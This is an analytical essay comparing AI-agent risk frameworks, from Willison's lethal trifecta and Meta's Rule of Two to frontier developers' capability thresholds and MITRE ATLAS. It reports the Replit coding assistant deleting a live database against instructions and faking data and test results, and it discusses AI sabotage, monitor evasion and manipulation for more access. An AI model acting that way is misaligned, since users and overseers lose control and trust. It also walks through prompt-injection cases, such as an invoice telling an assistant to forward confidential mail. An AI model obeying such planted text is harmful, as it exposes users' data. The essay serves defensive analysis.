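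They also want to match scrutiny to risk, with a light check for simple agents and a stricter one for agents that run code or manage servers. They write that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier. This seems right when an existing agent gets a new tool, but it's a poor way to compare different agents. An agent that can only make payments could easily do more damage than one that plans, converses and searches the web.

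Khoo and colleagues' remaining reason is that people without technical training understand actions. A finance manager who doesn't know what context poisoning is can probably still think of several things that might go wrong when software sends email in the company's name. This reason is plausible, and it matters because the scores depend on knowledge of the business. However, they don't report testing the framework with such people.

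### The Researcher and the Vibe Coder

Khoo and colleagues apply the framework to two hypothetical agents. One, the Researcher, takes a question, plans its research, searches the web and writes a report. Its three capabilities are planning, natural language communication and internet access, and 38 risks apply to it. The imaginary company keeps only risks that score at least 3 for impact and at least 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks with 17 controls between them. Use of a compromised model, for example, is excluded. It scores 3 for impact but only 1 for likelihood because the company gets its models from trusted providers.

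The Vibe Coder builds simple web apps for people who can't program, and puts them on a staging server where users can try them before release. It has seven capabilities, including running code, managing files and managing systems, and 48 risks apply. This company is more cautious and sets both thresholds at 3, which leaves 25 risks. Khoo and colleagues rate one of these, the deletion of database tables or files, 3 for impact because nothing on the staging server is in real use, and 4 for likelihood because Replit's coding assistant has already done this.

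The published figures don't match the published register. The register ends at RISK-046, but the Researcher's 10 remaining risks include RISK-053 and RISK-054, and the Vibe Coder has 48 applicable risks, more than the register contains. The appendix that scores the Researcher has only 28 rows, one of which appears to be a duplicate, and marks nine as relevant. The main text most likely refers to an earlier, longer register.

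The appendix still shows how much the thresholds matter. Khoo and colleagues attribute the Vibe Coder's longer list of risks partly to its lower likelihood threshold. Lowering the Researcher's threshold in the same way would add no risks to its list, because none of those below the threshold scores at least 3 on both scales.

These examples illustrate the procedure but can't show whether it finds the right risks, because Khoo and colleagues invented both agents and chose the scores. They acknowledge that ARC has not been evaluated empirically, and in the 2026 conference version they leave validation of the risks and controls to future work.

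### How far ARC looks ahead

In principle, a list of actions can cover risks earlier than a list of attacks can. The office assistant's company can write down "runs code" on the day it installs the tool, before anyone has thought of a way to abuse it. ARC's first step works this way, but two later steps depend on past evidence.

Combining elements, failure modes and hazards produces many candidate risks for an ARC register. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only those that academic research or industry case studies support, and they applied this test to their own draft. The standard is close to the one for Feasible, the lowest maturity label in ATLAS, so a risk that is too new for ATLAS may also be too new for an ARC register.

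A low likelihood score can also rule out a risk. In the Researcher example, reproducing copyrighted text scores high enough for impact, at 3, but is dropped because it scores only 2 for likelihood. That score is low partly because nobody had demonstrated the problem in agents that search the web and summarize several pages. Assessors can still give a high likelihood score without such evidence. Khoo and colleagues give controversial content a 4 because it is easy to produce, even though academic papers had not systematically demonstrated it.

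The framework is still partly forward-looking. The evidence test is only a suggestion, and it removes risks but leaves capabilities in place, so the company's form still records that the assistant manages files. A control such as versioning also works whether the cause of a deletion is familiar or new. But Khoo and colleagues' main answer to new threats is to update the register regularly, which is also how MITRE keeps ATLAS current.

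The ARC framework acknowledges that some risk remains even when teams use its register, and calls this residual risk. For example, filters trained on past jailbreaks may not catch new attacks. Residual risk also comes from interactions between capabilities. ARC's entries cover capabilities one at a time, so teams have to look for these interactions themselves.

### The lethal trifecta

The theft of the office assistant's mail is a risk of this kind. Reading a stranger's invoice, opening confidential messages and sending an email each do little harm alone. The danger comes from one agent doing all three. Simon Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Its three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry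 the data out.

Willison doesn't trust filters to stop prompt injection because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. He considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by web security standards. He argues that users who connect their own tools can stay safe only by avoiding the full combination.

The office assistant has the full combination. Its mailbox connector gives it access to private data and to text from anyone who knows the address, and its email-sending tool can send data out. If the company removed that tool, web search could still send data out. Willison gives the example of an email that asks an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them, an attack that could also be tried on the office assistant's mailbox.

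A tool-by-tool review can miss the trifecta because the three parts don't correspond one-to-one with tools. Willison describes an attack on a GitHub connector that supplied all three parts by itself. The connector could read public issues, which anyone can write. It could also access private code and publish that code in a proposed change.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

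- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, such as a file, a booking or a setting. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not work autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check. Meta partly modelled the rule on one that Google's Chromium browser team adopted in 2019. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, describes the Chromium rule as saying that browser code should combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

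Property C makes Meta's rule broader than the trifecta. In his series of posts *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison points out that his trifecta covers only data theft. If the invoice contained an instruction for the office assistant to wipe a project folder, the Rule of Two would apply but the trifecta would not, because no data would leave the company.

Meta's own example is an email assistant, so its three ways of complying are easy to apply to the invoices:

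- Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders and gives up open web search. This may not stop the attack, because the sender of the invoice could be a genuine supplier whose account an attacker has taken over.
- Without B, the assistant loses the mailbox and everything else that is confidential. This prevents the theft, but also the job.
- Without C, an employee approves each message, or the mail server accepts only colleagues' addresses. The company also has to stop web requests from carrying data out and run scripts in a sandbox where they can't change anything important. The finance team still gets its total.

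Removing C looks best here. Exchange rates could come from a fixed source, or the assistant could look them up before opening the mailbox and then lose web access. Meta allows this kind of change during a session if it blocks the path from untrusted input to harmful action.

The office assistant's notes cause a further problem because they carry over from one session to the next. Meta applies the rule to each session separately, and treats a fresh context window (the text a model works from) as the start of a new session. If the assistant copies an instruction from a malicious invoice into its notes in March, a job in April starts with an attacker's text even if it reads nothing new from outside the company. The company would have to treat the notes as untrustworthy input or keep outside text out of them.

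### Disputes about the rule

Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C can still do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much, for instance in a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on how well a company judges what is sensitive. For example, a company might not realise that a project folder is sensitive until it loses the only copy of a contract stored there.

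Meta also says that the rule doesn't deal with agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. An office assistant that reads only internal documents complies because it doesn't process untrusted input, even though it can access private data and change files. It can still delete the contract by mistaking it for a duplicate, an accident that ARC has an entry for. Unlike ARC, the trifecta and the Rule of Two address only prompt injection. Willison arrived at the trifecta after collecting dozens of reports of data theft. Like lists of attack types, both rules come from past attacks, but they describe an agent's access, so they also apply when an attacker uses new wording or a new hiding place.

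Human approval is a weaker fallback than it sounds. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command while working with a coding agent. Only 13.6% refused, as Willison reports in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. Anthropic's "auto mode", which makes such decisions automatically, would have blocked 89% of the commands. An employee who must approve every email from the office assistant may soon start approving them without reading them.

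There is also new evidence against the rule's premise that nobody can reliably stop prompt injection. In the summer of 2026, at Anthropic's request, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Evidence from 2025 had supported the premise. Willison describes a study in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and adapted their methods as they went. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

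That is a big improvement, but limits on access are still necessary. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, the result would be statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4%, and an attacker can send many emails. The attempts also came from only 72 scenarios, all for coding agents. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which an agent installs a malicious software package as an apparently normal step in running tests. He still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

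OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, takes the same approach. It limits outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but does not try to keep injected text out of the model's input. Willison likes it because the limits are fixed rules that don't depend on an AI model an attacker could fool. He also considers outside communication the easiest of the three parts to restrict without making an agent much less useful.

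### Why combinations strain a flat list

Adding combinations to a list of affordances would make it much longer. ARC's 13 capabilities make 78 pairs and 286 triples, so a register with a row for each combination would have 364 rows before anyone considered failure modes or hazards. Even the office assistant, with seven capabilities, has 21 pairs and 35 triples.

A more detailed list makes the problem much worse. If a team splits each capability in two, for instance by separating reading files from writing them, the resulting 26 entries make 325 pairs and 2,600 triples. The extra detail is often worth having, since reading and writing carry very different risks, but it makes a complete review of the combinations impractical.

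Most of these rows would be empty or uninteresting. For example, nearly every agent combines planning with natural language communication. The trifecta and the Rule of Two save work by focusing on one combination that matters. But someone had to notice that combination first, and there may be others that nobody has noticed.

The two rules also classify access differently from ARC. "Private data" isn't one of the 13 capabilities, because it describes what the files contain, not what the agent does with them. "File and data management" covers both an agent that sorts public press releases and one that reads the payroll. A company that wants to check for the trifecta therefore has to record, next to each affordance, what data it gives access to and who can write to its sources.

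### Apollo Research's steps for context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues also begin with access, but they focus on loss of control, where people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. They use the term only for events that could do serious damage to a whole country or worse, so an agent that deletes a company's database counts as a "deviation" instead. Their steps are still general enough to use in an ordinary office.

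They would prefer to sort by what models are able and inclined to do, and call such a framework "intuitive and ideal", but they think it isn't ready. Researchers disagree about which capabilities and propensities could lead to loss of control, which smaller skills make them up, and at what level each becomes dangerous. For instance, they disagree about whether an AI system would have to be able to copy itself. They also disagree about how to assess the combined effect of several capabilities. Officials can limit what a system has access to before these questions are settled.

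Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on three things outside the model.

**Deployment context** is a system's use and its surroundings. A system that transcribes old military documents and one that helps select targets are both used by the military, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. Assessing deployment context means deciding whether it is high-stakes, then examining how a failure might spread to connected systems. Stix and colleagues name critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes settings, and would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

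Next, an organization considers whether the task needs each affordance, works out every action the affordance could make possible and what harm could follow, and limits it accordingly. The organization also accounts for the possibility that a future system might manipulate people into giving it more affordances.

**Permissions** limit the affordances that remain. An organization applies least privilege and weighs the benefit of each permission against the loss of human oversight. For example, a system allowed to run any code can do so without its user knowing. The same warning about manipulation applies here. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that login credentials may let an agent into a system without specifying which actions it is authorized to take there.

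The office assistant's context is fairly low-stakes unless its server is connected to something important. The necessity test could remove open web search, because a fixed source of exchange rates would be enough. The assistant still needs email, but only permission to write to the finance team.

Code execution is harder to assess because nobody can list every action that running code makes possible, though the task arguably needs it. A team can realistically consider only broad groups of actions, such as deleting files or contacting other machines, and rely on a sandbox for the rest. Stix and colleagues take affordances one at a time in this step, although they criticize capability thresholds for ignoring combinations. A team that followed the steps exactly could approve the mailbox, the web search and the email tool separately and so give the agent the lethal trifecta.

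Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the report, recommends this analysis as a standard part of AI risk assessment, especially in high-stakes settings. Stix and colleagues expect it to become less effective over time, for two reasons. Restrictions make a system less useful, so companies and governments will face growing pressure to loosen them as models improve. A much more advanced model might also persuade people to give it more access, or get around the restrictions in ways that nobody can foresee now.

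## Dangerous-capability evaluations: sorting risk by model capability

Stix and colleagues think it is too early to sort loss-of-control risks by what models can do. The companies that build the most advanced models sort by capability anyway, partly because a developer can test a model before release but can't inspect deployments that don't exist yet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous capabilities, sets levels for them and links safeguards to those levels.

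### From a feared harm to a safeguard

A developer starts with a harm it wants to prevent, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people, and describes how it could happen. In one scenario, a small group has some scientific training but lacks the practical experience to carry out an attack, and a model gives them the help they need. The dangerous capability in this scenario is coaching people through laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

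The developer next sets a threshold for this skill. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.

The developer then tests the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a threat simulation in which novices work through a stand-in for the main steps of an attack, some with a model and some without. The result is the difference in their success rates, often called uplift. Suppose 10% of the novices without the model finish and 30% of those with it do. The model has tripled the success rate, and the developer has to judge whether that is "significant" help. This is easier to judge honestly if the developer decided what would count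 as significant before seeing the results. Trials with people are slow, so developers also use question sets and automated tasks, which are cheaper but less realistic.

In the last step, the evaluation result determines the safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, calls promises of this kind "if-then commitments" and notes that they rely on accurate evaluations.

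In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues set out the approach, separating tests of whether a model could do extreme harm from tests of whether it is inclined to. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied it to the company's Gemini 1.0 models in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They tested persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (spreading and sustaining itself without human help) and the models' reasoning about themselves, and found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on frameworks like these.

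### Three frameworks in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capability areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels, High and Critical. At High, a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI requires safeguards before release. At Critical, a model could open up new routes, and OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal advisory group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide whether to deploy. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the April 2025 framework as the foundation of its approach.

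Anthropic's thresholds are more detailed. Besides its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, it has a higher one for novel weapons. A model crosses the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom the team would otherwise need to recruit. For automated research, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, with two years' progress happening in one, and automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81.

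Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. The April 2026 version merged the categories of misalignment and machine-learning research, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked" levels in some areas. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, before the company deploys a model broadly.

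| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Main categories | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |
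| Levels | High and Critical | A written threshold for each category | Critical levels, with tracked levels in some areas |
| What crossing one triggers | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Protections the company plans to apply whatever rivals do, and stronger ones it recommends to the whole industry | Added protections, and an approved safety case before broad release |

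The last row has changed the most. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do, and the company says it cannot commit on its own to the second list. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

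This is a reasonable worry, but it weakens the thresholds. For the most dangerous categories, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It would prefer outside bodies to judge these arguments, and acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good one. Critics make similar complaints about the other two companies. Google DeepMind's framework still depends on the company's own judgement, according to the commentary on it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

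### Ruling a threshold out

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a threshold can become hard to apply. Anthropic's policy at the time had a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like.

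If a model fails at easy versions of a job, a tester can be fairly sure that it can't do the whole job. If the model passes, the tester learns much less, because test tasks never cover everything an entry-level researcher does. The developer can then write harder tests, ask its staff for their opinion, or act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic came close to the last of these. It had promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Unlike the test, such a report assesses whether a model might use its position to undermine the company's work, which depends on the model's inclinations, its access and how it is monitored, as well as its skill. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. The current version has a much higher automation threshold, which concerns the whole research staff, and Anthropic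 notes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

### What the test allows

A model's score also depends on what the testers let it use. In a test of hacking skill, they decide whether the model can run code, search the web and use standard attack software, and how many attempts and how much time it gets. In this sense, a capability test always includes a set of affordances.

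The number of attempts can greatly change the result. Suppose a model breaks into a practice server in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The same model can therefore look like a poor hacker or a fairly good one, depending on which figure is reported. The 64% figure is more relevant if an attacker can retry freely and can tell when an attempt has worked. This is often the case in hacking, but much less so in laboratory work, where each failure may waste weeks and a success may be hard to recognize.

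Computing power has a similar effect. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, a reasoning model's score commonly rises from about 20% to about 80% when it gets a hundred times as much computing power to answer. A developer that tests a model with little computing power may therefore find it harmless, while a government or a rich criminal group could use more and get much better performance. Refusals can also hide skill, as GPT-3.5's did, so testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or a reliable way to get round the refusals.

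Developers sometimes fail to test the full extent of a model's capabilities. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it probably had not badly underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps. It had also finished one round of tests three days late so that its teams could improve their methods, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

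The same review describes a forecasting problem that better prompting doesn't solve. The first policy called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, so that a warning would come well before a model reached a dangerous level. Anthropic found that it could not confidently predict capabilities that far ahead, and relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. A capability test measures what a model can do with the tools available at the time, so the result will understate the model's abilities if someone later builds better tools.

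A low score in a developer's report should therefore reassure the office assistant's company only if the test gave the model at least as many tools, as much time and as many attempts as the company does. The assistant has a work server, web access and unlimited attempts. A model that failed to find a server's flaw in a one-hour test without the web might find it over a weekend with web access.

### Skills picked out by threats

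Dangerous-capability evaluations are organized by skill rather than by attack, but a skill gets a heading when somebody connects it to a severe harm, usually by imagining an attacker. No developer has a list of everything a model can do. OpenAI, for example, doesn't track a model's ability to write sonnets, because nobody has described how that ability could lead to thousands of deaths. Anthropic's thresholds even describe the attackers, with undergraduate degrees in one case and millions of dollars and recent PhDs in another. The company said it revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern".

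Persuasion shows how much this choice matters. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a persuasion category, whose highest level covered content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's explanation that persuasion risks don't fit its definition of severe harm.

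Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back too, with risk tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how it meets new legal requirements. The two companies had made opposite decisions within half a year because they had different ideas about which harms belonged in their frameworks. Models had certainly become more persuasive in the meantime, but that doesn't explain the difference.

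This approach is therefore a hybrid, and it shares a weakness with attack lists. If nobody has imagined a route to disaster, evaluators won't know to test for the skill it requires. But the approach handles variety within a category well. For example, a threshold for hacking skill applies whether the model finds a familiar flaw or invents a new kind of attack.

Thresholds can also depend on access, and Anthropic accurately heads its column "Capability or usage threshold". Its category of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and to use subterfuge. The company expects this to apply first to AI used inside AI companies, where a system could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Reliance and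 access depend on the deployment, so the same model could be over the threshold in Anthropic's own offices and under it in a school.

### Modest skill and wide access

Most of what could go wrong with the office assistant requires far less capability than any of these thresholds. A model could score near zero on every dangerous-capability test and still delete the only copy of a contract, or follow instructions in an invoice to forward confidential mail, because these actions require only ordinary file and email tools. A stronger model might be safer in some respects because it would be better at telling a duplicate from an original, but it could also do more damage if someone turned it against the company.

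Developers leave these cases out on purpose. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and handles other concerns through its usage rules and separate research. This division is sensible for a developer, but a customer would be wrong to assume that a model below the threshold is safe to connect to their mailbox.

Pre-release tests also can't cover the permissions a model will have in a particular deployment, such as when a customer later connects it to a power grid. Stix and colleagues argue that if capable systems have broad access in critical places, a plain malfunction could set off a disaster even if researchers had solved the problem of giving AI the right goals.

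A developer has good reason to test a model's capabilities, because it can't know every later deployment. It may sell one model to many thousands of customers, who connect it to tools the developer never sees and change those connections every week. All of these deployments share the same model. If that model lacks the skill to help build a biological weapon even with generous tools and skilled prompting, no customer's choice of connectors is likely to supply it. Capability testing also suits the risk from criminals, who choose their own tools. In the breach of Mexican government agencies, for example, testing the attackers' model for hacking skill would at least have addressed the right danger.

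The answer is weaker where the developer is also the user. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind know exactly which of their own code and servers their models can reach, and could list those affordances today. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings partly does this, as does OpenAI's framework, which the critique of the 2025 version praises for covering risks from misaligned models inside the company. Developers could also publish the tools and budgets they used in each test, so that customers could compare them with their own.

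### One number for all skill

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a much simpler way to measure model capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. Pachocki sees most AI methods as ways to use the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

The measure comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Testers take text that was not in the training data and record the probability p the model gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −log p over all the tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would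 have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it picked at random from four equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures with the proposal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, that the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on text from OpenAI's codebase. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

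Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, turned the idea into a proposal on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind, the same worry that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy. They don't propose a first limit or say who would check compliance.

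Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss "an excellent research tool", but he thinks using loss as a limit has three drawbacks.

The main problem with limiting loss is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, which combines many benchmark results. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable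 model.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily change its training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to pursue the wrong things. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

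Pachocki had anticipated part of this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four problems that Pachocki himself named: the measure is hard to compare between companies, it is detached from evaluations people can act on, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. So he and Kaplan agree that loss leaves out a lot, and differ mostly over how much a limit should rely on it.

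Larsen and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, give an extreme example of gaming a limit on perplexity. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it ended. They still favour the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow development and others could improve the standard later.

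Perplexity is the extreme case of sorting by model capability. It involves no attackers, tools or permissions, and it doesn't distinguish one skill from another. That leaves little room for disputes over which categories belong in the framework, like the one developers had over persuasion. It also means that a company could not tell from perplexity whether its office assistant had become better at hacking or at adding up invoices. Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are specific abilities that he singles out because of the harm they could lead to, much as the capabilities in the older frameworks were chosen.

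## What lists of attacks show and what they hide

Unlike a score for hacking skill or a perplexity figure, a list of attacks can show the office assistant's company how an attacker would get in, what the attacker would do next, and which steps would leave a trace in the logs. Suppose the logs show that the assistant searched the mailbox for the word "password" and then sent a message to an address it had never used before. Either event might be innocent. An analyst who knows ATLAS would recognise possible credential harvesting followed by possible exfiltration, and would know to look further back for the email that started it. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar benefit of MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary networks, which is that an analyst who receives an alert also learns where the event fits in a larger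 attack.

MITRE gets this clarity by describing what adversaries do, one technique at a time. That approach works less well when there is no adversary, or when the danger comes from combining techniques.

### Harm without an attacker

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using Replit's coding assistant and had told it not to change any code. It deleted a live database anyway, then made up data to cover the error, according to *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. *DELETE Happens*, a digest of press reports by the security vendor PointGuard AI, adds that the assistant faked test results and that the lost data included records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

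The OECD could classify this event easily, because it looks for an AI system's involvement and a resulting harm. The event has no natural place in ATLAS, where every technique belongs to an adversary. An analyst could file the deletion under the ATLAS entry on data destruction through an agent's tools, but the made-up data would be harder to place. Trend Micro, a security company, argued more generally in a series of articles on rogue AI that accidental risk often comes from a weakness, not from an ATLAS technique or an OWASP vulnerability.

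OWASP files the event under Rogue Agents (ASI10), an entry that Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes these agents as "compromised or misaligned", while Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training lesson, describes them as "malicious or compromised". Nobody is known to have compromised Lemkin's assistant, and it's hard to call a bungled coding job malicious, so the case fits well only if the definition includes misalignment.

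Snyk's account of the danger fits Lemkin's case even less well. Snyk warns that each of a rogue agent's actions may look reasonable, so rules that check actions one by one can miss a harmful pattern. In Lemkin's case, one forbidden action destroyed the data. A rule that checked each action and rejected any deletion in the live database would have stopped it.

ASI10 therefore names the event but does little to help a company find the next accident. For example, the office assistant deleted the only copy of a contract because it wrongly guessed that there was a duplicate. It didn't defy any instruction or conceal anything, so "rogue" would be an odd description. Tool Misuse (ASI02) fits much better, because it covers agents that use legitimate tools in unsafe or unintended ways, including by deleting valuable data. OWASP lists ambiguous instructions, misalignment and prompt injection as possible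 causes of such misuse. A company that relied on ASI10 alone to find accidents would probably look for agents that disobey and miss those that make mistakes while following instructions.

In defence of attack lists, many protections against attacks also work against accidents. A company worried about an attacker destroying data through its agent might remove the agent's permission to delete, or require a person to approve each deletion. Either measure could have saved Lemkin's database. Monitoring can also detect both. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls a technique "ambiguous" when the traces defenders can normally observe don't show whether the intent was malicious or benign. An alert for mass deletions would go off for an attack or an accident, and the analyst could work out the cause afterwards.

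But the company first has to decide that these measures are worth the inconvenience. A team that rates data destruction as an attack will consider who might want to attack the agent and how they would reach it. If the app is experimental, hardly anyone may want to, so the risk gets a low score and the agent keeps its permission to delete data. MITRE doesn't promise that ATLAS covers accidents, so the fault lies with anyone who uses it as a complete risk register.

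### How attackers join techniques together

Even when there is an attacker, a list of techniques can leave out what makes the attack dangerous. The best evidence comes from people who used a model to attack others. This evidence concerns ATT&CK and bears only indirectly on attacks against agents. However, ATLAS has the same structure and might well have the same problem.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done, identified the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

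Every observation fit somewhere in ATT&CK, but this is weaker evidence of the framework's coverage than it seems. Anthropic had chosen accounts with enough detail to map, and people who search a summary for techniques will mostly find techniques, so the count leaves out anything else about the attack.

Guru and colleagues also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. With the additive score, someone who built working malware with Claude's help but had no known victim might get zero for impact and still keep the points for the other two components. The score shows how much attention an actor deserves from defenders, not whether an attack will succeed.

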